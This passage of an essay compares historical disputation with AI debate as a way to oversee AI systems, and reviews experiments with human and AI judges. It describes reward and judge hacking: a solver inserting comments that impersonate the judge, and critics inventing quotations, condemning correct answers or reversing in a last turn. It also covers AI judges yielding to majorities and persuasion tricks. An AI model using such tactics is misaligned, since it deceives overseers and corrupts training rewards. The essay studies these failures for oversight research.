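| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Questioned one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| Read a debate, then voted in groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes |
| Read a debate, then voted, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |

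The first row is the main result. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right at the start and 53 at the end. After correcting for the number of tests, chance alone would produce a change that large about three times in a hundred.

The improvement is real but modest. The group started below 50 per cent, so people who merely doubted their first answer and guessed again would also have raised the score, though only to about 50. The final score of 57.6 per cent isn't clearly better than guessing in a group of this size, and the nine-point gap between the final scores for debate and consultancy may also be due to chance. The stronger evidence is that people's answers improved after a debate but not after a consultancy.

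The experiment in the third row tested whether a debate corrects a person's wider beliefs. Judges read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same subject. The results don't settle whether the benefit carries over. Carro and colleagues infer that it does, because the final score was about the same as in the first row. But the rise from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent wasn't statistically significant, and the difference between the two final scores could plausibly have been as much as 13 to 15 points in either direction.

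Highly confident readers were right more often. Among people who had read a debate on the same statement, 61.3 per cent were right overall, compared with 75 per cent of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only 28 per cent were that confident, so an overseer who accepted only their judgements would leave most questions undecided.

### Why voting helped people

The two voting rows reuse answers that people had already given, so they don't confirm the main result independently. They do show that majority voting exaggerates whatever tendency the individuals have. If three judges decide separately and each is right 57.6 per cent of the time, their majority is right 61.3 per cent of the time. If each is right 41.3 per cent of the time, the majority is right 37.1 per cent of the time. A debate that moves judges from slightly below half to slightly above it therefore makes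 more difference to a group than to a single judge.

Discussing the question after reading the debate did not improve accuracy. In the discussion groups, 52.0 per cent of people were right at first, 63.0 per cent after reading the debate and 62.2 per cent after three to ten minutes of conversation. Among people who discussed the question with two AI models, the share rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent. Chance could explain both this rise and the slight fall after conversation in the discussion groups.

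### AI models as judges

A company training a model needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so in practice the judge would often be another AI model. Carro's team gave the same debates to eight such models. The six results below are for judges that had received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
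| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the first and last changes are statistically significant, and they go in opposite directions. The larger models' training data probably included the facts already, so a debate could add little. The small model, Gemma, fairly often started with the right answer but switched to a wrong one in response to the debaters' arguments.

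The experimenters also instructed some models to hold false beliefs, to see whether a debate would correct them. Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief was right 13.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 8.1 per cent after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent. These figures are hard to interpret, because the experimenters told the models both to keep to a point of view and to revise it if the debate gave good reasons. A model that kept its false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

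Panels of AI judges behaved less sensibly than groups of people. When three copies of Claude discussed a debate, a judge in the minority often gave in to the other two, and did so more often when it was right (25.8 per cent of the time) than when it was wrong (17.7 per cent). Requiring the panel to agree cut its accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent in panels of seven judges drawn from several different models, but the experimenters had also given those judges different personalities, so the gain may not have come from mixing models.

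### A critic who knows more than the judge

Elasky's team tested when debate helps an AI judge, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges. One model, the proposer, solved the problem. A second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution and argued for its view, and the judge then decided whether the solution was right. Neither debater had to defend an answer it considered false, and the judge saw everything. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic.

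They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones, so a judge who approves everything does badly. The critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings, although in one of those the gain was only 7 points with simpler instructions. In the other two pairings the critic made no measurable difference.

Elasky and colleagues trace the split to two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. If the critic says that a program fails when the input list is empty, for example, the judge should work through the program with an empty list rather than just note the disagreement and weigh the two opinions. In the two failed pairings, judges checked the solution much less often once a critic joined.

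When the critic helped, it did so mostly by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions. That is the more valuable correction for training, since a model rewarded for bad answers learns to give more of them. Removing the later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from one good objection.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the data can't show which mattered more. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a rewritten account from June 2026 that added mathematics problems, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal write that the judge can be weaker than the debaters but must have a minimum level of ability.

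### Training debaters to win

All these experiments used existing models without further training, although the original proposal was to train the debaters. A model rewarded for winning may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of learning to be right. Researchers call this judge hacking. It is a form of reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score without doing the task.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026 without any training. It had a model write 50 solutions to each problem and looked at which ones the judge liked best, since training makes such answers more common. On programming problems, choosing solutions this way raised the judge's approval but made the solutions less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. Choosing the critic's most damaging objections as well made no measurable difference, so an ordinary critic was about as useful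 as a highly persuasive one. The main results come from only 28 problems, and the method costs about $500 a question.

The most encouraging result comes from an experiment in which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, all then or previously at Google DeepMind, trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). RLAIF is training with rewards from an AI judge. In the ordinary version, a solver called Alice answers and the judge decides whether she is right. In the debate version, a critic called Bob argues that she is wrong, and he gains what she loses. One model plays both Alice and Bob. The researchers used the right answers only to measure the results.

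Without Bob, Alice's rewards rose while her mathematics got worse. She learned to cheat by inserting comments into her solutions that impersonated the judge or an opponent. Ninety per cent of her solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30 per cent complete, and nearly all did by 60 per cent. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob present, her accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without him, and it stayed near the peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed a little under half of the gap. The difference at the peak is small. It matters more that accuracy didn't collapse afterwards, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

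Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he was rewarded for defeating Alice, and by late in training he rarely conceded. He pointed out steps she had skipped, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems. When the researchers used a much weaker judge, Bob invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the question, and the judge often believed him. Giving Alice an extra turn to reply made up for much of the damage.

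The good result also depended on limiting Bob's criticisms to 150 words. In early trials, they grew longer and longer until he won almost every debate, because the judge was impressed by length. The limit solved this problem. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably produces judge hacking unless the rules restrain the players. However, a subtle error may need more than 150 words to explain. It is also unclear whether the benefit would persist outside mathematics, where a judge has no definite final answer to test.

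Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026, with worse results for the critic. The solver again became more accurate, but the critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, whether or not it was correct. In a longer version of the debate, the critic would first call the solution correct and then denounce it in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. As a result, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The solver could still improve because a correct solution remained its best chance of winning, even when that chance was small.

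That experiment used easier problems, and Kenton's team points out that the models could already solve most of them when training began. The critic therefore had little mathematics left to learn, and persuasion may have been the easiest thing for it to improve. In both studies, the critic became better at beating the solver without becoming a more reliable guide to whether the solution was right.

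### Letting the advisers agree

If the wish to win causes the trouble, one remedy is to remove it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes its method from human mediation. Two AI advisers that have given different answers look for the "crux", the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. After each exchange, either may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then gives the final answer.

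The team tested this on 620 expert-level questions in science and other subjects, and counted only cases where one adviser was right and the other wrong.

| Method | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No advice | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two separate advisers, no exchange | 57.0% |
| Cooperative method | 62.1% |

Debate did very badly in this experiment. One of the two answers was always correct, so a judge guessing at random would have scored 50 per cent on average. Reading two advisers who did not respond to each other was more useful than reading a debate between them.

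The cooperative method should also be compared with the better adviser in each pair, which was right 64.6 per cent of the time on average before any discussion. A judge who knew which adviser was better and always accepted its initial answer would have beaten the cooperative method on average, without reading the exchange. The method was more accurate than the better adviser for one pair, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, but clearly less accurate for the other, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

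The judge also had little to do, because the advisers agreed in almost every case and the judge accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. If both advisers settled on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap", neither argued against it. The method therefore mainly tests how well two advisers can correct each other. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than cooperation.

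Jiang's team assumes that the advisers are trying to be honest. That assumption may be good enough for everyday use of AI models, and the results suggest that making two honest advisers argue against each other can waste what they know. But oversight also has to work when the advisers are dishonest, and the risk of collusion that discouraged Irving and colleagues from using shared rewards applies here too.

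### Where the results agree

The experiments conflict on several points, so a single figure for how much debate improves a verdict would not mean much. A chance to reply made no difference in Elasky's tests, helped a weak judge in Kenton's, and reduced accuracy on formal proofs in Arcadia's. Some AI judges did worse after debates that helped people.

The findings are more consistent about when an opponent helps. He is useful when he knows something the judge doesn't and can put it in a form the judge can test, such as a genuine quotation from the story or an input that makes a program fail. Block's litigants needed some idea of what the other side was hiding, and Elasky's critics needed to be better than the judge at spotting a wrong answer. When the opponent knows no more than the judge, his objections mostly add noise.

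The judge also has to check the arguments. Judges who treated the two sides as competing witnesses gained little or nothing, and the weakest models did worse than if they had heard no argument. The judge can be much less capable than the debaters but must be able to check the particular point they raise. With several judges, letting them vote separately has generally been safer than making them reach agreement.

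Competition also needs rules that deter dishonest tactics or make them ineffective. Penalties for lying and the threat of having their claims checked made Boudreau and McCubbins's experts more truthful, certified quotations stopped debaters from inventing evidence about a story, and a word limit kept Kenton's critic from winning just by writing more. Without such rules, a debater has as much reason to exploit the judge's weaknesses as to expose the other side's mistakes.

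## Where the historical comparison holds and where it fails

Some university rules against winning disputations by tricks resemble the ones that researchers now impose on AI debaters, but universities wrote theirs mainly for teaching. The table compares university disputation and AI debate with the pamphlet controversies, which adopted several of disputation's conventions.

| Feature | University disputation | Print controversy | AI debate |
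|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the claim | Usually the professor | The accuser, through his charges | The user or experimenter sets the question; the AI systems choose or receive answers |
| Must both sides defend an answer? | No, only the respondent | Usually, since each reply drew new charges | Yes with two equal debaters; no with a solver and a critic |
| Who bears the burden of proof | The opponent | The accuser in theory, but unanswered charges counted as proved | Depends on the design; the prover in prover-estimator debate |
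| Permitted moves | Syllogisms; concede, deny or distinguish | Almost any argument, with a reply expected to every point | Short free speeches, or claims split into smaller claims |
| Who judges, and with what stake | The praeses, who had often written the theses, or nobody | Readers, many of them partisan, and sometimes a government | A person or a weaker AI model, usually with no side |
| What the winner gains | Practice, honour or a degree | Reputation, and sometimes his job | A reward that changes how the system behaves |
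| What record survives | The theses, rarely the arguments | The pamphlets | The whole exchange |
| How often it is repeated | A few times per student | A few rounds over months or years | Thousands of times or more in training |

### An opponent with no answer of his own

In most disputations, only the respondent defended a position. The opponent tried to contradict it and did not have to propose an alternative. The Leipzig disputation of 1519, where the disputants took turns attacking and defending, was an exception.

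Many AI experiments use two equal debaters instead. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, for example, prompts each debater to defend its own answer and attack the other's. If exactly one of the two answers is right, refuting one establishes the other. Refuting a thesis in a disputation did not establish an alternative. If a student at Tartu failed to defend the thesis that there are four elements, the audience learned at most that something was wrong with the thesis or the student, not how many elements there are.

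Disputation is closer to newer designs in which a critic tests a single answer. Elasky and colleagues use a critic that assesses the proposer's solution without writing a competing one. This suits oversight, because a supervisor usually has one piece of work to accept or reject. It also avoids a weakness of the two-answer format, in which the judge must reward one answer even if both are wrong.

Elasky's critic is free to agree with the solution, whereas university statutes forbade disputants to agree. If an opponent has to object to every thesis, the judge learns nothing from the fact that he objects and has only his arguments to go by. When a critic often agrees, and is usually right when he doesn't, his objection is itself evidence against the solution. The ban made sense as a way to exercise students, but it would be a poor rule for finding out which theses were true.

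### Who loses when nobody can find the flaw

The burden of proof in a disputation lay with the opponent, so a false thesis stood if he could not find the flaw in it. Older forms of AI debate have a similar weakness. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* explains that a debater who cannot find a flaw in the other side's argument loses, which gives debaters a reason to use obfuscated arguments.

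Prover-estimator debate reverses this. The estimator wins if neither side can find a flaw, so the prover has to supply an argument that holds up under doubt. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice writes a large change to a program and Bob reviews it. Finding a bug by reading code is hard, but Bob can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. If Alice's tests cover the code well, it is probably sound, even though Bob may doubt any single test. If the code has a flaw that neither can find, Bob gives Alice's claims low probabilities, and she cannot reliably show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

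Prover-estimator debate therefore has unequal roles, as disputation did, but the opposite default. The university's default, which was to let a thesis stand unless someone refuted it, did little harm in a class because the thesis usually came from a textbook and the aim was to make the opponent work. An overseer who used the same default would accept wrong answers whenever the mistakes were too well hidden for anyone to refute.

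Leibniz's defence of God's goodness would have failed under the newer rule. As a respondent, he needed only to show that his opponent had proved nothing, but as a prover he would have had to give positive reasons to think that the universe contains more good than evil.

### A judge with a side

The praeses was seldom neutral, since he was often judging an attack on his own theses. AI researchers try to keep the judge out of the argument. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) instructs its AI judge to remain neutral and not to add arguments or evidence of its own. Under those instructions, a praeses could not have intervened when his student defended the theses badly.

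Experimenters can also reward judges for correct verdicts. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, paid each judge $4.50, plus 50 cents for a correct verdict. Nobody could have paid the Zurich council this way, because there was no agreed answer to check its verdict against.

The expert also has a different role. Carro and colleagues describe the usual design of oversight experiments, called "sandwiching", in which a non-expert works with a capable AI system that may not be trustworthy, and an expert supplies the answers used for scoring. The expert does not take part in the debate, so researchers can see whether the arguments helped the non-expert. In a disputation, the expert presided, so a correct ruling may have come from his own knowledge rather than from the arguments.

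Both practices depend heavily on the judge, and this remains a problem even when he has no stake in the outcome. Liu's team had two AI debaters accuse different suspects in four detective stories with known culprits, before judges who had not read the stories. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias. The rewritten speeches pushed an early impression, used impressive jargon, contained a logical fallacy, or ran longer with an extra supporting reason. Sometimes this helped the debater accusing the real culprit, and sometimes the one accusing an innocent person.

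Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 14 points. It helped false accusations as well as true ones, so it made the verdict depend less on who was guilty. None of the four styles had a statistically significant effect on its own.

The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so ordinary debates would probably show a smaller effect. But training also selects arguments that persuade a judge, so the selected debates may be a better guide to what trained debaters would do.

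Seventeenth-century disputants knew about some of these tricks. A respondent could use technical language to look as if he had an answer, inventing a distinction that nobody would accept outside the hall. The praeses knew the subject, so he could have exposed this more easily than a lay judge, but he may not have wanted to if the distinction protected a thesis of his own.

### Training on the verdict

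A student might learn what his professor liked to hear. But he also read books, heard other lectures and faced other opponents, so one bad ruling would not have affected him much. In debate training, an AI system may learn mainly from the verdict.

Kenton and colleagues had their AI judge vote eight times on each solution. A debater that won six votes received a reward of 0.75, and its opponent received 0.25. Averaging the votes reduces the effect of chance, but the same model cast all eight, and the researchers did not change it during training. If it consistently misjudged some kind of argument, all eight votes would tend to be wrong together, and a debater would earn an undeserved reward each time it used that kind of argument.

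Even a small bias matters when debates are repeated so often. If one of two evenly matched debaters adopted a style that raised its chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points, it would win about 586 debates out of 1,000 instead of 500. Nobody in a disputation hall would notice such an advantage. Training that reinforces whatever wins would make the style more common, even though it has nothing to do with the truth. This is a projection, since Liu and colleagues did not train their debaters, but the judge hacking that researchers have seen with AI judges works in the same way.

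The attitude that Locke and Spener complained about is also easy to find in AI debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) includes a prompt telling the debater that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty" and suggesting that it use what it knows about the judge's persona. These instructions were deliberate, since the theory of AI debate assumes both sides want to win and relies on each to expose the other's lies. The researchers also told the debaters they would lose points for unverified evidence.

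Universities relied partly on honour to restrain disputants. AI designers cannot, but they can change the reward, run the game again and measure the result. They should still be careful about borrowing old rules. *Communication Principles For Controversies* argues that norms of argument change with social groups and media. In polite seventeenth-century conversation, for instance, contradicting an equal called for words that saved his face. A rule that worked among men who feared for their reputations may do little to restrain an AI system whose only penalty is a lower score.

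### Does every point need an answer?

Both practices require participants to answer each step of an argument, which is probably the most useful thing they share. In a disputation, the respondent had to repeat the argument and deal with its premises one by one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a similar exchange about a program. The reviewer says that a function gives the wrong result for a certain input, and the programmer traces the calculation to show that it doesn't. The reviewer challenges one step, which depends on an outside library. The programmer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system uses a different version, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

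A logic professor at Uppsala would have recognised the method of this exchange, in which each reply narrows the dispute to whatever the other side has just denied. But the exchange ends at a fact that an outsider can check, whereas many disputations ended when the opponent ran out of time or arguments.

The version of the rule that pamphleteers followed, in which an unanswered charge counted as proved, is much less useful. It favours whoever raises the most points whenever an objection takes fewer words to make than to answer, even if both sides have the same word limit. Suppose an objection takes 20 words to state and 60 to answer, and each side may use 150 words. The critic can raise seven objections and the defender can answer two, so the critic wins by five unanswered points even if all seven objections are bad.

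Disputation was better at preventing an opponent from winning by starting many lines of argument at once, because it made him prove a denied premise before he raised anything else. Irving and colleagues required a single line of argument, which has the same effect. Under either rule, an opponent can still choose a bad line.

Another remedy is to let the judge decide which omissions matter. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, the AI judge must note each "dropped" argument (one that got no reply) and consider whether dropping it significantly weakens that side's case. A debater can therefore ignore a petty charge without automatically losing. But the judge must then tell petty charges from serious ones, which a weak judge may find difficult.

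Evidence is mixed on whether making more arguments wins debates. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, their critic eventually won almost every debate by writing more. In Liu's experiment, longer speeches had the largest estimated effect of the four styles, about 11 points, but the effect could be due to chance.

In one study of human debaters, by contrast, engaging with the other side went along with winning. *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* (2016) examined public debates in which speakers try to persuade an audience. It tracked words that one side introduced during the discussion and the other side then used at least twice. There were about ten such words per debate, and the eventual winners took up more of their opponents' words than the losers did. The study could not show that engagement caused the wins, or that the winners were right.

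### Who has drawn the comparison

Researchers on AI debate have mostly used models other than historical disputation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues trace the theory to computer science research, begun in 1981, on how a verifier with limited computing power can judge between competing provers with unlimited power. Liu and colleagues based their debates on Public Forum and Lincoln-Douglas, two modern competitive debating formats.

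No paper on AI debate appears to rely on Pietist practice or on early modern disputation more generally. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) comes closest, since its reference list includes an edition of Descartes's *Meditations* with selections from the *Objections and Replies*. For the *Objections and Replies*, scholars sent Descartes written objections, and he published them with his answers. This was an early modern argument between opponents, but it was not a disputation and had no judge.

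The closest connection is to an older exercise, the medieval games called *obligationes*, in which the opponent gave the respondent a statement to maintain and then tried to make him contradict himself. Allen (2026) drew on these games in *Elenchus*, which describes a computer system where an AI model acts as the opponent and a human expert as the respondent.

Suppose the players are in Oxford and the opponent's statement is "This hall is in Paris". The respondent has to accept this for the game. The opponent then proposes "Paris is in France", which the respondent grants because it is true. Next the opponent proposes "This hall is in France". This is false, but the respondent has to grant it because it follows from what he has already accepted. If he denies it, he contradicts himself and loses. The game trains people to keep track of their commitments, but it doesn't help them find out where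 the hall is.

Allen changed this by letting respondents choose their own statements, so that the exercise tests what they believe. The AI opponent looks for "tensions", sets of assertions and denials that a person cannot reasonably hold together. The respondent can resolve a tension by withdrawing a statement, refining it, or arguing that there is no conflict. The system records a logical connection only if the respondent accepts it, so a false alarm wastes a turn but does not corrupt the result. A conflict the AI misses is more serious, because nobody may ever raise it.

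Allen tried the system on 350 words from PROV, a web standard for recording where data came from. The respondent was an expert who had helped edit the standard. The AI extracted ten claims from the text and raised seven challenges, and the session ended with nineteen claims. One challenge made the expert withdraw a claim that a particular relation was enough to track a thing's identity across different contexts. The surviving theses from Halle don't show anyone changing position in response to an objection.

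Six of the seven challenges matched issues that the standard's developers had debated, according to a later history based on 8,820 emails and other records. That is encouraging, but the expert already knew the standard well, and the AI model's training data may have included discussions of it. Allen presents the session as an illustration and does not claim that it led to any discoveries. There was only one session and no comparison with another method.

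Elenchus also doesn't test whether a less knowledgeable judge can tell who is right, which is the part of AI debate that matters most for oversight. As Allen points out, the human in Elenchus puts forward their own position, rather than choosing between other people's positions as in AI debate. The system does support the idea that disputation can help experts clarify their views.

Another proposal comes from Jeffrey Bishop and Charles Freiberg of Saint Louis University, whose *From Essay to Disputation* (Church Life Journal) suggests a course in which students dispute answers written by AI. One student checks the facts, one attacks the answer, one defends it and one presides. The whole class, including the four speakers, then votes on whether the answer stands up to scrutiny.

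Bishop and Freiberg want to teach students to reason together now that AI can write their essays. But their exercise comes quite close to oversight, because people who did not produce an answer decide whether to trust it after hearing both sides. If the teacher used questions with answers she already knew, the class could compare its votes before and after the disputation to see whether it had moved toward the right answers. The course as they describe it does not include such a test.

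### When a machine can check the proof

Leibniz wanted arguments written in a form so strict that a reader could check them without trusting the author. Proof checkers such as Lean now make this possible in mathematics. A person or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results, so eloquence and rank don't affect the result. Such a program would have rejected the young Leibniz's faulty inference.

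When a machine has checked a proof, a debate judge does not have to decide whether the conclusion follows. Nor is an opponent needed to find gaps, because the checker rejects any proof that has one. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant. If somebody wants a theorem about all whole numbers but accidentally states it only for positive ones, the checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Liu and colleagues raise a similar concern about automatic checks in AI training, which can approve work that does not do the intended task.

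Most questions in AI oversight have no such checker. Kenton and colleagues give the examples of summarising long documents, open-ended research, and trade-offs between values. Elasky and colleagues add creative writing and the design of scientific experiments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* covers only AI research and avoids value judgements, but one of its sample questions is still how a system that operates a computer should store information for reuse. Engineers could test several designs, but they could not formally prove that any of them was appropriate.

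Nor could a proof checker have settled the quarrel over the measure of force, which turned on the premises and not on the inference.

Debate could still make more use of mechanical checks. In the example of the program, the debaters need judgement to find the step that matters, but checking the version number settles the point regardless of who argues better. Elasky and colleagues used test problems that allowed checks of this kind, and they regard it as an open question whether their approach would work in fields without a program to check the answers.
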